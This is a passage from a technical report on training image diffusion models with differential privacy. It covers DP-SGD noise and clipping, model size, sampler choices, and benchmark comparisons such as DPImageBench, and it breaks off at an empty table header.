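The noise multiplier itself depends on the length of training. If one step satisfies ε₀-level privacy on its batch, then T steps satisfy a total ε of order qε₀√T, a rule that *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) restates from Abadi and colleagues' work. For one step, the Gaussian mechanism needs a σ proportional to 1/ε₀. Solving for σ gives

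σ ∝ q√T / ε = B√T / (Nε)

with a further factor that depends only on δ. Putting this into the formula for the length of the noise gives

σC√p / B ∝ C√(Tp) / (Nε)

The noise in the averaged gradient does not depend on the batch size B. A larger batch needs a larger noise multiplier because each image is used more often, but dividing by B cancels the increase.

The rule fits the MNIST runs well. Training for 300 passes with batches of 4,096 takes about 4,400 steps, and an ε of 1 allows a μ, the ratio of sensitivity to noise, of 0.27. The rule predicts a noise multiplier of q√T/μ, or about 16.8. Dockhorn and colleagues used 18.3 because their accounting was slightly looser.

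The number of images matters most, since the noise is inversely proportional to it. A hospital with 5,000 scans would need noise 12 times as long as for the 60,000 MNIST digits, given the same network, number of steps and privacy budget. At ε = 1, this noise would be about 70 times as long as the longest possible gradient. Longer training also requires more noise. Bonnaire and colleagues' unprotected model needed about 100,000 steps to produce good faces, and training for that many steps would require noise nearly five times as long as training for 4,400.

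For large budgets, the rule overstates how much the noise falls. When μ is large, ε grows partly with μ², so raising ε tenfold lowers the noise by less than a factor of ten. In the MNIST runs, going from ε = 1 to ε = 10 reduced the noise multiplier by a factor of 7.3.

The rule also fails when the noise multiplier falls below about 1. The noise then hides the images in the batch poorly, and the privacy loss of a step grows roughly exponentially in 1/σ², not in proportion to 1/σ as the rule assumes. Suppose the trainer kept the 4,400 steps and ε = 1 but cut the batch from 4,096 images to 64. The rule would allow a multiplier of 0.26, but even 0.6 is too small. At 0.6 the noise would already have a length of 12, compared with 5.9 for the large batch.

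So very large batches help by keeping the noise multiplier in the range where the rule holds. They also reduce the ordinary randomness that comes from training on a sample of the images. They help in a third way if the trainer fixes the number of passes through the data instead of the number of steps. A batch four times as large then means a quarter of the steps, which halves the length of the noise in each step.

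Computing power limits the batch size. Step 2 needs a separate gradient for every image, so DP-SGD uses far more memory than ordinary training. In Opacus, the software library that Dockhorn and colleagues used, peak memory grows with the square of the batch size. For CelebA, they halved the batch to 2,048 to fit it on their hardware.

### Could a better method need less noise?

Averaging the noise over T steps reduces its length by a factor of √T, from C√(Tp)/(Nε) to C√p/(Nε). Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved in 2014 that little improvement on this is possible in general. They studied convex losses, which have no local minima apart from the global one, with bounded gradients and weights. For every (ε, δ)-DP method, there is some dataset on which its loss exceeds the minimum by order √p/(Nε). This holds for any noise distribution, so replacing Gaussian noise could improve the worst case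 only by constant or logarithmic factors.

The bound shows that any method that avoids the factor √p must exploit structure in the problem, such as gradients that lie mostly in a few directions. It doesn't rule out a good private image generator, because neural network losses aren't convex and the proof uses datasets built to make all p directions matter.

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, derive a different limit, on the noise multiplier, that doesn't depend on p. They assume the trainer shuffles the images and makes a single pass through them in M steps. Their attacker sees every noisy update and knows the batch sizes and the sum of the clipped gradients of all images except the target, whose gradient reaches the clipping threshold.

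This attacker can subtract the other gradients from each update. What remains is M samples of noise, one of which also contains the target's gradient if the target was in the data. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, that gradient shifts its sample by 1/σ. The largest of M standard normal values is usually around √(2 ln M) or a little less, so a shift larger than this tends to stand out. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that meaningful privacy requires

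σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the minimum noise multiplier is 0.29. With a smaller multiplier, the attacker's false positive and false negative rates add up to at most 0.56, whereas random guessing gives 1. The minimum falls very slowly as M grows. Training on 5.8 billion images in batches of 256 would still require a multiplier of at least 0.17. The result also extends to batches drawn independently, with a slightly weaker bound on the attacker.

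Reaching the minimum is necessary for privacy but far from sufficient. At a multiplier of 0.29, the CIFAR-10 example has an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25. Dockhorn and colleagues' multipliers for MNIST range from 2.49 to 82.5, all far above that dataset's minimum of about 0.43. This limit does not determine the noise for image generators with large batches and useful privacy budgets.

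Ertan and van Dijk also trained image classifiers with the minimum noise, using several batch sizes. After 25 passes on CIFAR-10, noise and clipping together reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier from 82.2% to 43.4% with batches of 128, from 79.5% to 61.9% with batches of 512, and from 54.5% to 48.3% with batches of 4,096. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise had a length of about 7.5C with the smallest batches, 2.1C with the middle size and 0.36C with the largest. Larger batches made the noise far less harmful, but they also meant fewer training steps, so accuracy without noise was much lower too. The researchers chose the learning rate and other optimiser settings for training without noise and kept them for private training, so a carefully tuned private classifier would probably lose less accuracy.

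Standard privacy accounting for DP-SGD assumes an attacker much stronger than someone who sees only the finished model. A hospital that publishes the final weights but not the intermediate updates may therefore leak less than its ε suggests, though nobody has a general proof of how much less for neural networks.

### The separate harm from clipping

Gaussian noise has a mean of zero, so it cancels over many steps, but the error from clipping doesn't, because clipping shortens only the long gradients.

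Suppose a network has a single weight. Nine images have a gradient of −0.5, and a tenth has a gradient of 9, so the average is 0.45. Clipping with C = 1 shrinks the tenth gradient to 1 and changes the average to −0.35, so the trainer moves the weight in the wrong direction. More steps or a larger batch of similar images would not correct this. In a medical collection, the longest gradients are likely to come from unusual scans that the model fits badly, so clipping would reduce the influence of those scans the most.

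A higher clipping threshold C would distort the gradients less but require proportionally more noise. Dockhorn and colleagues found that C = 1 worked well across their experiments and that larger values did much worse. Smaller values made little difference, probably because once C is below the length of almost every gradient, lowering it further shrinks the clipped gradients and the noise by the same factor, and their optimiser, Adam, rescales its updates to compensate.

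Conditional diffusion models, which generate an output to match given information, may suffer more from clipping. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied a model that fills gaps in electricity readings and forecasts future ones in *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero*. Many diffusion models, including some image generators, use a mechanism called AdaLN-Zero to convert the given information into numbers that scale and shift the values inside each layer. An unusual input, such as a record with long gaps, can make these numbers large and produce a very long gradient. Clipping then shrinks every part of the gradient by the same factor, including the parts that were a normal size.

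In one experiment with ordinary private training, using C = 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.03, clipping shortened 56% of the gradients. One gradient in a hundred was longer than about 76, and clipping cut it to length 1. Limiting the size of the input information and of the scaling and shifting numbers, without changing DP-SGD itself, lowered the forecasting error from 0.556 to 0.296, compared with 0.208 for a model trained without privacy. At a noise multiplier of 0.2, the same limits lowered the error from 1.646 to 1.262.

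Reduced clipping may not explain these gains. At a multiplier of 0.03, the error nearly halved, but the share of clipped gradients fell only from 56.1% to 55.6%, and the average clipping factor rose only from 0.73 to 0.75. The limits may also have made the network less sensitive to noise in its weights. The tests also provided almost no privacy, since all the multipliers were between 0.03 and 0.2, and Ertan and van Dijk's minimum for 200 steps per pass is about 0.31. The experiment shows that a few extreme inputs can produce very long gradients, but not how much this matters for images at a useful privacy budget.

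Clipping the gradients without adding noise shows how much of the harm comes from clipping and how much from noise. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) reports this comparison for a small language model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. With a clipping threshold of C = 10, training with clipping alone and training with full DP-SGD ended at a similar loss, but the loss fell much more slowly with noise. The paper also tests two smaller thresholds and an automatic one. In all four settings, the noisy run had the higher loss at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400, and the gap narrowed later in training.

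This suggests that noise mainly slows training. In private training, the extra steps also use privacy budget, so each step needs more noise. But the model had already learnt language from public text and needed only a small adjustment. A diffusion model that starts from random weights has much more to learn, and may use up its budget before it can make up for the slower training.

### Are smaller networks better?

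If only the length of the noise mattered, private networks should be as small as possible. Dockhorn and colleagues found that smaller models performed better across their experiments, and suggested that this may be because the noise grows with the number of weights. Their networks had 1.75 to 1.8 million weights, while the best unprotected CIFAR-10 generator at the time had over 100 million. They also kept the networks small to save memory.

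However, De and colleagues (2022) and several other groups found that larger classifiers could do better than smaller ones under DP-SGD.

Gong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, using diffusion models with 3.8 million to 80 million weights. They looked most closely at PrivImage, a diffusion model that first trains on public images chosen for their similarity to the private ones. The table shows how accurately classifiers trained on PrivImage's output classify real images.

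| Weights in the network | Accuracy, batches of 4,096 | Accuracy, batches of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| 11.1 million | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| 19.6 million | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| 44.2 million | 79.5% | 79.5% |

These results don't show the steady decline in accuracy that we would expect if longer noise did more damage in larger networks. From the smallest network to the largest, the noise became 3.4 times as long at a given batch size and noise multiplier, yet accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Gong and colleagues emphasise the fall from 78.2% to 76.0% and attribute it to the additional noise in the larger network, but the next larger network had the highest accuracy of all. With the larger batch, accuracy never fell as the network grew. Differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

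The reason may be that much of the noise falls in directions that hardly affect the loss. Suppose noise changes each weight by a random amount with standard deviation s. The effects proportional to s average out to zero, and the expected increase in the loss is approximately

½ s² (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₚ)

where hⱼ is the curvature of the loss for weight j, a measure of how steeply the loss rises as that weight moves away from its best value. If the loss is flat in some direction, noise in that direction makes the noise vector longer without making the loss worse. A larger network has more weights, but if the total curvature stays about the same, so does the harm, and the larger network can represent more detail. This is only a local approximation. Over thousands of steps, noise can carry the weights far enough for a flat direction to stop being flat.

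There is some direct evidence that gradients lie mostly in a few directions. One layer's gradient can be written as a matrix, whose singular values measure how much of the gradient lies in each of a set of perpendicular directions. According to Dadsetan and Rudzicz, Li and colleagues (2022) found that these values decay exponentially, and used this to explain why large private models work better than their number of weights would suggest.

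Random matrix theory shows how much easier a gradient is to detect when it is concentrated in few directions. If each entry of an m by n matrix contains noise of standard deviation s, a direction remains detectable when its singular value exceeds about s(mn)^¼. For a layer with 512 by 512 weights, that threshold is 22.6s, while the noise as a whole has a length of 512s. A gradient concentrated in one direction can therefore be detected even when the noise is over 20 times as long. If the same gradient were spread evenly over hundreds of directions, each part would be too small to detect.

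Plain DP-SGD doesn't separate the strong directions from the rest, so it applies all of the noise to the weights. Dadsetan and Rudzicz found that training went faster when they partly restored the original pattern of singular values after adding the noise. This step is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Low-rank fine-tuning addresses the problem more directly by training only a small number of new weights.

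These explanations may reconcile the results on model size. A classifier outputs only a label, whereas a denoiser predicts every pixel at every noise level, so its gradients may be spread over more directions. Dockhorn and colleagues' denoisers also had to learn everything from the private images, whereas PrivImage's had already learned what photographs generally look like, so its private training had less to change. Measuring the singular values of the gradients would test these explanations directly, but neither team did so.

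## How does a noisy gradient become a fault in the picture?

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients during training, which shifts the denoiser's weights. The denoiser then estimates the clean image less accurately, and generation combines many of these estimates into each picture.

### From the weights to the denoiser

The model uses the same weights at every noise level, so one noisy update disturbs its predictions for both pure static and nearly clean images. Some of the damage cancels out over training. Dockhorn and colleagues also generate their pictures with a moving average of the weights over roughly the last thousand steps, which smooths out the noise from recent updates. The averaging uses no privacy budget because it is post-processing.

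*From Score Matching to Diffusion* (Hurault, Terris and colleagues, 2025) traces the remaining error in a simple case with Gaussian data and a denoiser that is a linear function of its input. Even without privacy noise, training at a fixed learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating around the right values, because each step uses a random image and random diffusion noise. The weights are correct on average, but a finished model has only one set of weights, and its errors carry over into the distribution of generated data. Privacy noise would add to this fluctuation, though the analysis doesn't include it.

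### From the denoiser to the picture

Let s be the standard deviation of the diffusion noise in an image x, and D(x, s) the denoiser's guess at the clean image. Generation follows the score, which is unrelated to quality scores such as FID:

score = (D(x, s) − x) / s²

With a perfect denoiser, the score points where an image's likelihood increases fastest. If the denoiser's guess is wrong by e, the score is wrong by e/s².

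In the simplest sampler, which adds no fresh noise, a step from level s down to level s′ replaces x with

(s′/s) · x + (1 − s′/s) · D(x, s)

Each step replaces the current picture with a weighted average of that picture and the model's guess. A step that lowers the noise by 2% therefore mixes 2% of the guess, and 2% of its error, into the picture. Later steps shrink that error along with the rest of the picture, but they also base new guesses on it, which can preserve the error.

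If the data are Gaussian and all later guesses are correct, an error that enters the picture at level s reaches the finished picture multiplied by v/√(v² + s²), where v is the standard deviation of real images in the direction of the error. At s = 5, about 89% of the error survives if v is 10, but only 2% if v is 0.1. Photographs vary most in broad patterns, such as the brightness of the background, and least in fine detail. Early errors in broad patterns therefore tend to last, while later steps largely remove those in fine detail.

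### How the errors add up

A standard bound covers the whole process. It measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over real images of the logarithm of their probability under the true distribution divided by their probability under the generator. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. For random sampling, which adds fresh noise at each step,

KL divergence ≤ ∫ E‖D(x, s) − D*(x, s)‖² / s³ ds + starting term

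D* is the best possible guess, E is the average over real images with noise of level s, and the integral runs from the smallest noise level to the largest. The starting term measures the difference between fully noised real images and the pure noise that generation starts from.

The bound follows from a theorem by Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*. They integrate ½g² times the squared score error over time, where g² is the rate at which the noise variance grows. If we use s as the time variable, the variance is s² and g² is 2s. A score error of e/s² then contributes ½ · 2s · e²/s⁴, or e²/s³.

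*Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) uses a different noising process, which shrinks the image as it adds noise. Its bound contains the unweighted integral of the squared score error over time t. Substituting s = √(e^(2t) − 1) turns this into the same integral of e²/s³, so the two results agree.

Chen and colleagues also account for the finite number of steps. They bound the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Up to a constant factor, it is at most the sum of a starting error that shrinks exponentially with the length T of the noising process, an error from the step size, and the score error times √T. They assume that:

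- the true score changes smoothly with x at every noise level (it is Lipschitz);
- the data have a finite variance and a finite KL divergence from a standard Gaussian;
- the average squared score error is below a fixed limit at every step.

The guarantee from Chen and colleagues holds even if the score is badly wrong on rare inputs and the data form many separate clusters. Real images may break its smoothness assumption at zero noise, because they may occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. In that case, Chen and colleagues stop generation slightly early, and the guarantee is then about how close the output is to slightly noisy real images. The guarantee also doesn't apply to deterministic sampling, for which a low training loss alone is not enough, according to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching*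 (2022).

Because of the factor 1/s³, even small errors at low noise raise the bound a lot. An error of length 0.1 at every noise level from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.375 to it, while the same error at levels from 10 to 20 adds only 0.00004. But a faint grain that greatly changes an image's probability may be invisible to a viewer. When Song and colleagues weighted the training loss to match the bound, the probabilities improved but the FID got slightly worse. The bound guarantees a good generator if the denoiser is good enough, but we can't use it to predict how a flawed picture will look.

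The usual error bound can also be too pessimistic. Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026), in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, point out that its proof compares entire generation paths, although only the final picture matters and later steps may damp early errors. When the data don't form well-separated clusters, their bound replaces the factor √T with a smaller one that doesn't grow with T, plus a term that is negligible for small errors. When the data do form such clusters, the improvement still holds for properties with the same average in every cluster, but not for the clusters' relative sizes. A private generator could therefore produce convincing scans of two kinds of tumour in the wrong proportions.

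How much score error does privacy make unavoidable? Gao, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models*, answer this for general smooth distributions. With n records of d numbers each and a Lipschitz score, the lowest achievable average squared error is, up to logarithmic factors, the larger of

n^(−2/(d+4)) and (nε)^(−2/(d+2))

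The first term comes from limited data and the second from privacy. In two dimensions, with 10,000 records and constants ignored, the data term is 0.046. The privacy term is 0.032 at ε = 0.1 and 0.1 at ε = 0.01, so it is the larger of the two only at the smaller budget. For MNIST, d is 784, so ten times as many images would lower either term by less than 1%. Image generators do far better than these rates because images are much more regular than the worst case in the theory. Gao and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and a health survey, and describe the theory of private diffusion models as still limited.

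### Wrong layout and wrong texture

Early steps determine an image's layout and later steps its detail, because only broad patterns are detectable at high noise levels. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) illustrates this with two linear denoisers fitted to separate sets of small photographs of faces. Their outputs differed in global structure at high noise and in fine details at low noise.

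An error at high noise might put two strokes of a digit in places that don't fit together. Later steps then sharpen both strokes into a crisp shape that isn't a digit. An error at low noise leaves the digit readable but with speckled or ragged edges.

Dockhorn and colleagues' harder experiments mostly show the first kind of fault. At ε = 10, their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures have plausible overall colours but no clear objects, and the 64 by 64 pixel faces are recognisable as faces but distorted.

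Texture errors also occur without privacy noise. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) trained an ordinary denoiser on 100,000 CelebA faces. The denoiser barely improved images at a noise level of 0.05, and at lower levels its output was further from the clean image than the noisy input was.

### Which noise levels to train on

A trainer can choose how much training to devote to each noise level. Dockhorn and colleagues compared four standard configurations (v-prediction, EDM, VP and VE). These differ in how often they pick each noise level, how heavily they weight it in the loss, and how they turn the network's output into a guess.

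The table shows their results on MNIST at ε = 0.2. The second column gives the share of training weight on noise levels above 5, where static hides the digit. This share reflects the first two differences combined and is calculated from the published formulas, with EDM's loss as the common reference.

| Configuration | Weight above level 5 | FID | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| v-prediction | 7% | 97.8 | 84.4% |
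| EDM | 1% | 119 | 49.2% |
| VP | 0.5% | 197 | 24.2% |
| VE | 0.1% | 171 | 13.9% |

Accuracy falls as the weight on high noise levels falls, and with VE it is close to the 10% expected from guessing. Dockhorn and colleagues suggest that the broad layout is normally easy to learn, but that clipping and privacy noise make it difficult at a small budget, so it needs a larger share of the training. *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a related problem without privacy. A model does not learn to produce large weather patterns from pure noise if it never trains on noise heavy enough to destroy them.

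VP and VE also magnify errors at high noise levels, because their networks estimate the noise and converting that estimate to a clean image multiplies any error by s. At s = 80, an output error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.8 per pixel, on a scale where pixels range from −1 to 1. In v-prediction and EDM, the multiplier never exceeds 1.

The comparison between v-prediction and EDM is cleaner because they convert the output in almost the same way, but the results are mixed. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2, v-prediction had higher accuracy (71.8% against 66.6%) and EDM had the better FID (93.5 against 115). On MNIST, the two were nearly equal at ε = 1, and EDM had the better FID at ε = 10. The extra weight on high noise seems to help mainly when the privacy budget is very small. Dockhorn and colleagues didn't measure the denoiser's error at each noise level, which would have tested their explanation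 directly. Later methods such as *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) go further by dividing training into stages based on spatial and frequency features.

### Averaging over several noise draws

An image's gradient depends heavily on the noise level and noise image that the trainer draws at random for it. Ordinary training averages out this variation over many steps, but private training is limited to fewer.

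Dockhorn and colleagues therefore make K noisy copies of each image, average the K losses, and compute one gradient from the average. They call this noise multiplicity. On MNIST at ε = 1, with v-prediction, it had the following effect:

| Noise draws per image (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 76.9 | 60.1 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 36.9 | 34.8 |
| Classifier accuracy | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.4% |

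The averaging uses no extra privacy budget because it happens before clipping. However many copies the trainer makes, the image contributes one gradient of length at most C and the trainer adds the privacy noise once, so the sensitivity and the noise multiplier stay the same. Using the image in K separate training steps would let it influence the weights K times, and each time would count against the budget.

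Averaging over K draws reduces the variance of the loss by a factor of K. It doesn't change the privacy noise, but it makes more of the clipped gradient point in a useful direction. Suppose an image's gradient has a useful part of length 1 and a random part, perpendicular to it, of length 10. After clipping to C = 1, the useful part has length 0.10. Averaging over 32 draws shrinks the random part to about 1.8 before clipping, so the useful part has length 0.49 after clipping, about five times as large relative to the privacy noise. The benefit levels off once the random part is shorter than the useful part, which may be why the FID hardly changes between K = 16 and K = 32.

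On Fashion-MNIST the FID fell less, from 72.5 to 57.7, and most of the gain came from the second draw. The technique takes more computation because the denoiser has to process every copy. Training took about a day on eight graphics processors for MNIST and four days for CelebA. *DP-DocLDM* (2025) applies the technique to images of documents, and the guide *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) includes it among ways to improve private diffusion models.

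### Random sampling and the two kinds of quality

The choice of sampler can also change the pictures without changing the model. In deterministic sampling, an error at one step passes directly to the next, as *Adaptive Stochastic Coefficients for Accelerating Diffusion Sampling* (2025) explains. Random sampling adds fresh noise along the way. This noise partly erases the picture, including its errors, and the denoiser then rebuilds what was lost.

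The rebuilding relies on the same imperfect denoiser. *The Effect of Stochasticity in Score-Based Diffusion Sampling* (Schaeffer, Rosa and Valle, 2025) shows that added randomness corrects accumulated errors but amplifies the error of the current step. The randomness helps when the denoiser's errors are largest early or midway through generation, and can hurt when they are largest near the end.

Dockhorn and colleagues compared three samplers on MNIST. One is a deterministic version of DDIM, a standard method, and another is a random version. The third, Churn, repeatedly raises the noise level a little before lowering it again, and has adjustable settings. Each cell gives the FID, then the classifier accuracy.

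| Sampler | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic DDIM | 120, 84.8% | 50.4, 94.9% |
| Random DDIM | 97.8, 84.4% | 34.2, 94.9% |
| Churn, best FID settings | 61.9, 71.9% | 23.4, 93.4% |
| Churn, best accuracy settings | 104, 86.3% | 35.5, 95.3% |

Random DDIM had a much better FID than deterministic DDIM at both budgets, but their accuracy was almost the same. Part of the FID difference may come from the number of steps, since the random version took 1,000 and the deterministic one took 50.

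The two Churn rows come from the same trained models. At ε = 0.2, changing the settings made the digits look better, improving the FID from 104 to 61.9, but the accuracy of a classifier trained on them fell from 86.3% to 71.9%. Dockhorn and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a loss of variety. A classifier has to recognise unusual handwriting too, and it learns little from thousands of clean but similar digits.

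Besides differing in randomness, the FID settings used stronger guidance, which pushes each picture towards typical examples of the requested digit but reduces variety. At ε = 1, both settings used the same guidance and differed only in how much noise they added and at which levels. The trade-off was smaller but still present. The FID settings gave an FID of 23.4 and an accuracy of 93.4%, while the other settings gave 35.5 and 95.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar conflict in one of their examples, where randomness improved a measure that emphasises individual sample quality and worsened one that emphasises coverage of the real distribution.

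A hospital could therefore use the same private model to generate one set of scans for people to look at and another for training software, under the same privacy guarantee. But it would have to choose the settings without consulting the private scans. Dockhorn and colleagues searched dozens of combinations of settings for the best results and didn't count this search against the privacy budget.

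### Do diffusion models tolerate privacy noise better than GANs?

Before diffusion models, most private image generators were GANs. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture in one pass, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones. Only the discriminator is trained on real images, so only it needs DP-SGD, as *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. The generator then learns from a noisy discriminator's feedback.

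Dockhorn and colleagues give three reasons to expect diffusion models to tolerate privacy noise better than GANs. First, a denoiser is trained to minimise a squared error, whereas a GAN trains two networks against each other, which is unstable even without privacy noise and can end in mode collapse. Second, each denoising step is a simpler task than producing a whole picture at once, so the network may need fewer training steps to learn it. Third, random sampling can correct some of the denoiser's errors, while a GAN's generator produces the picture in a single pass.

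The researchers tested the second reason on a toy problem, using points in the plane that formed nine tight clusters. The GAN's generator and the diffusion model's denoiser had about 265,000 weights each. The researchers measured how much a small change in input changed each network's output. The denoiser's output changed much less than the GAN's, and also less than the output of the diffusion model's full chain of 100 steps. The diffusion model also matched the clusters better than the GAN did. Of its points, 37% lay within one standard deviation of a cluster's centre, compared with 39% in the real data and 57% for the GAN.

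This supports the claim that a denoiser has a simpler function to learn. But the researchers trained both models without DP-SGD, so the experiment doesn't show how either responds to clipping or privacy noise. It also doesn't show whether a simple network's errors, repeated over many steps, do less harm than one error in a complicated network.

Private models provide more direct evidence. On MNIST at ε = 1, the best GAN in Dockhorn and colleagues' comparison had an FID of 56.2 and a classifier accuracy of 80.1%. Their diffusion model reached an FID of 23.4 with one set of sampler settings and an accuracy of 95.3% with another. The GAN's results came from another team, which used its own network and tuning. The diffusion model needed noise multiplicity, meaning several noise draws per image, to beat the GAN on FID. With a single draw and random DDIM, its FID was 76.9, although its accuracy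 of 91.7% was still higher than the GAN's.

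## How much image quality is lost when it is measured?

Most later measurements start from the private diffusion models that Dockhorn and colleagues published in 2022 and revised in 2023. The table gives these models' scores at three privacy budgets. The FID and accuracy columns use different sampler settings, each tuned for that metric. The CelebA faces are shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

| ε | MNIST FID | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST FID | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | CelebA FID |
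|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61.9 | 86.3% | 78.4 | 72.3% | – |
| 1 | 23.4 | 95.3% | 37.8 | 79.4% | 71.8 |
| 10 | 5.01 | 98.1% | 18.6 | 86.2% | 21.1 |

At ε = 10, the digits score almost as well as those from a model trained without privacy protection, for which Wang and colleagues measured an FID of 2.0. But ε = 10 is a weak privacy guarantee, and digits are easy to generate. At the same budget, Dockhorn and colleagues got much worse FIDs of 97.7 on CIFAR-10 and 61.3 on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet is more varied than CIFAR-10, but it has over a million training images, so each training step needs less noise.

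A hospital that only wants a diagnostic classifier could skip the generator and train the classifier on real scans with DP-SGD. Dockhorn and colleagues compared the two approaches. On MNIST at ε = 1, a convolutional network reached 88.2% accuracy with direct private training and 95.3% when trained on generated digits. Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, did better with direct training at every privacy budget on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. With the best classifier for each approach, generated images gave clearly higher accuracy on MNIST, while on Fashion-MNIST direct training was ahead at ε = 0.2 and about level at ε = 1. Training on generated images therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy, at least for small greyscale images.

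### Twelve methods on equal terms

Published scores are hard to compare because papers use different networks, privacy accounting, public training data and test classifiers, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* points out. Gong and colleagues presented DPImageBench at the CCS security conference in 2025 to remove these differences. Its seven private datasets are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), EuroSAT (satellite images), CelebA, and Camelyon (microscope images of lymph nodes, some with cancer).

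They shrank all larger images to 32 by 32 pixels and generated 60,000 images with each method. The generators have about 3.8 million weights each, except in Private Evolution, which uses a ready-made public model. The table gives FID and classifier accuracy at ε = 10. DPDM is Dockhorn and colleagues' method.

| Method | Privacy noise on | Public images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
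| DP-MERF | features | no | 106.3, 81.3% | 214.1, 29.0% | 251.6, 58.3% |
| DP-NTK | features | no | 69.2, 91.3% | 346.9, 28.2% | 234.5, 64.1% |
| DP-Kernel | training loss | no | 38.9, 93.6% | 161.4, 25.1% | 217.3, 68.7% |
| GS-WGAN | feedback to a GAN's generator | no | 47.7, 75.3% | 194.4, 21.3% | 291.8, 58.9% |
| DP-GAN | gradients | no | 30.3, 92.7% | 138.7, 30.5% | 66.9, 79.6% |
| DPDM | gradients | no | 4.4, 97.7% | 110.1, 36.8% | 29.2, 79.5% |
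| DP-FETA | averaged images, gradients | no | 3.4, 98.1% | 95.3, 43.3% | 27.8, 82.9% |
| Private Evolution | vote counts | yes | 45.3, 32.7% | 9.2, 75.3% | 69.1, 64.9% |
| PDP-Diffusion | gradients | yes | 3.8, 97.4% | 18.4, 70.1% | 6.1, 84.8% |
| DP-LDM | gradients | yes | 99.1, 95.5% | 47.4, 64.8% | 45.4, 84.7% |
| DP-LoRA | gradients | yes | 95.4, 97.1% | 27.8, 77.2% | 36.8, 87.0% |
| PrivImage | gradients | yes | 2.3, 97.8% | 13.1, 78.4% | 10.1, 82.9% |

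This report takes DP-FETA's CIFAR-10 FID from *From Easy to Hard++* because the benchmark's own table seems to repeat the CIFAR-100 scores in that row. *From Easy to Hard++* uses the benchmark's code.

On Camelyon, a classifier trained on real images reaches 87.7% accuracy, and training on DP-LoRA's images instead lowers this by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, no method without public images exceeds 43.3%. Private Evolution does well on CIFAR-10 but very badly on digits, because its public generator was trained on ImageNet photographs.

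The same method at the same nominal privacy budget can score very differently from one paper to another. At ε = 1, *From Easy to Hard++* reports an FID for DPDM of 36.1 on MNIST and 153.9 on CelebA, while Dockhorn and colleagues reported 23.4 and 71.8. *From Easy to Hard++* uses a larger network, a different δ and, on MNIST, half as many training steps, and it doesn't tune the sampler for each dataset. A gain of ten or twenty FID points between papers may therefore come from tuning.

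### Some data lose far more than others

The next table shows DPDM's results on all seven datasets at ε = 10. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on the real images, where a reliable figure exists.

| Dataset | Training images | FID | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55,000 | 4.4 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 97.7% | 99.7% |
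| Fashion-MNIST | 55,000 | 17.1 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 85.6% | 94.5% |
| CelebA | 145,064 | 28.8 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 91.8% | 97.7% |
| Camelyon | 269,538 | 29.2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 110.1 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 36.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 130.2 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 6.4% | – |
| EuroSAT | 21,000 | 168.8 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 72.8% | – |

The FID on CIFAR-10 is 25 times as high as on MNIST, even though the two runs used the same budget and batch size and CIFAR-10 has nearly as many training images. MNIST digits are a few strokes on a black background, while CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles in many poses and settings, so the model has much more to learn from gradients of similar quality.

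Precision hardly varies between datasets, whereas recall falls from 0.73 to 0.01. Low recall suggests that the model covers only a small part of the variety in the real pictures. The precision figures suggest that most generated pictures resemble some real one, though I wouldn't fully trust those figures.

The CIFAR-10 pictures that Dockhorn and colleagues printed show no clear objects. DP-GAN has the highest precision on CIFAR-10, 0.67, with an FID of 138.7. A vague picture can apparently be close enough to a real one in feature space to count as a match.

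### How much of the loss comes from the noise?

Generated images are lower in quality than real ones even without privacy, so comparing privately generated images with real ones overstates how much quality the noise removes. *From Easy to Hard++* separates the loss due to generation from the loss due to privacy for FETA-Pro, a 2026 successor to DP-FETA that also uses no public images. Each cell gives FID and accuracy.

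| Dataset | Real images | Generated, no privacy noise | Generated, ε = 10 | Generated, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
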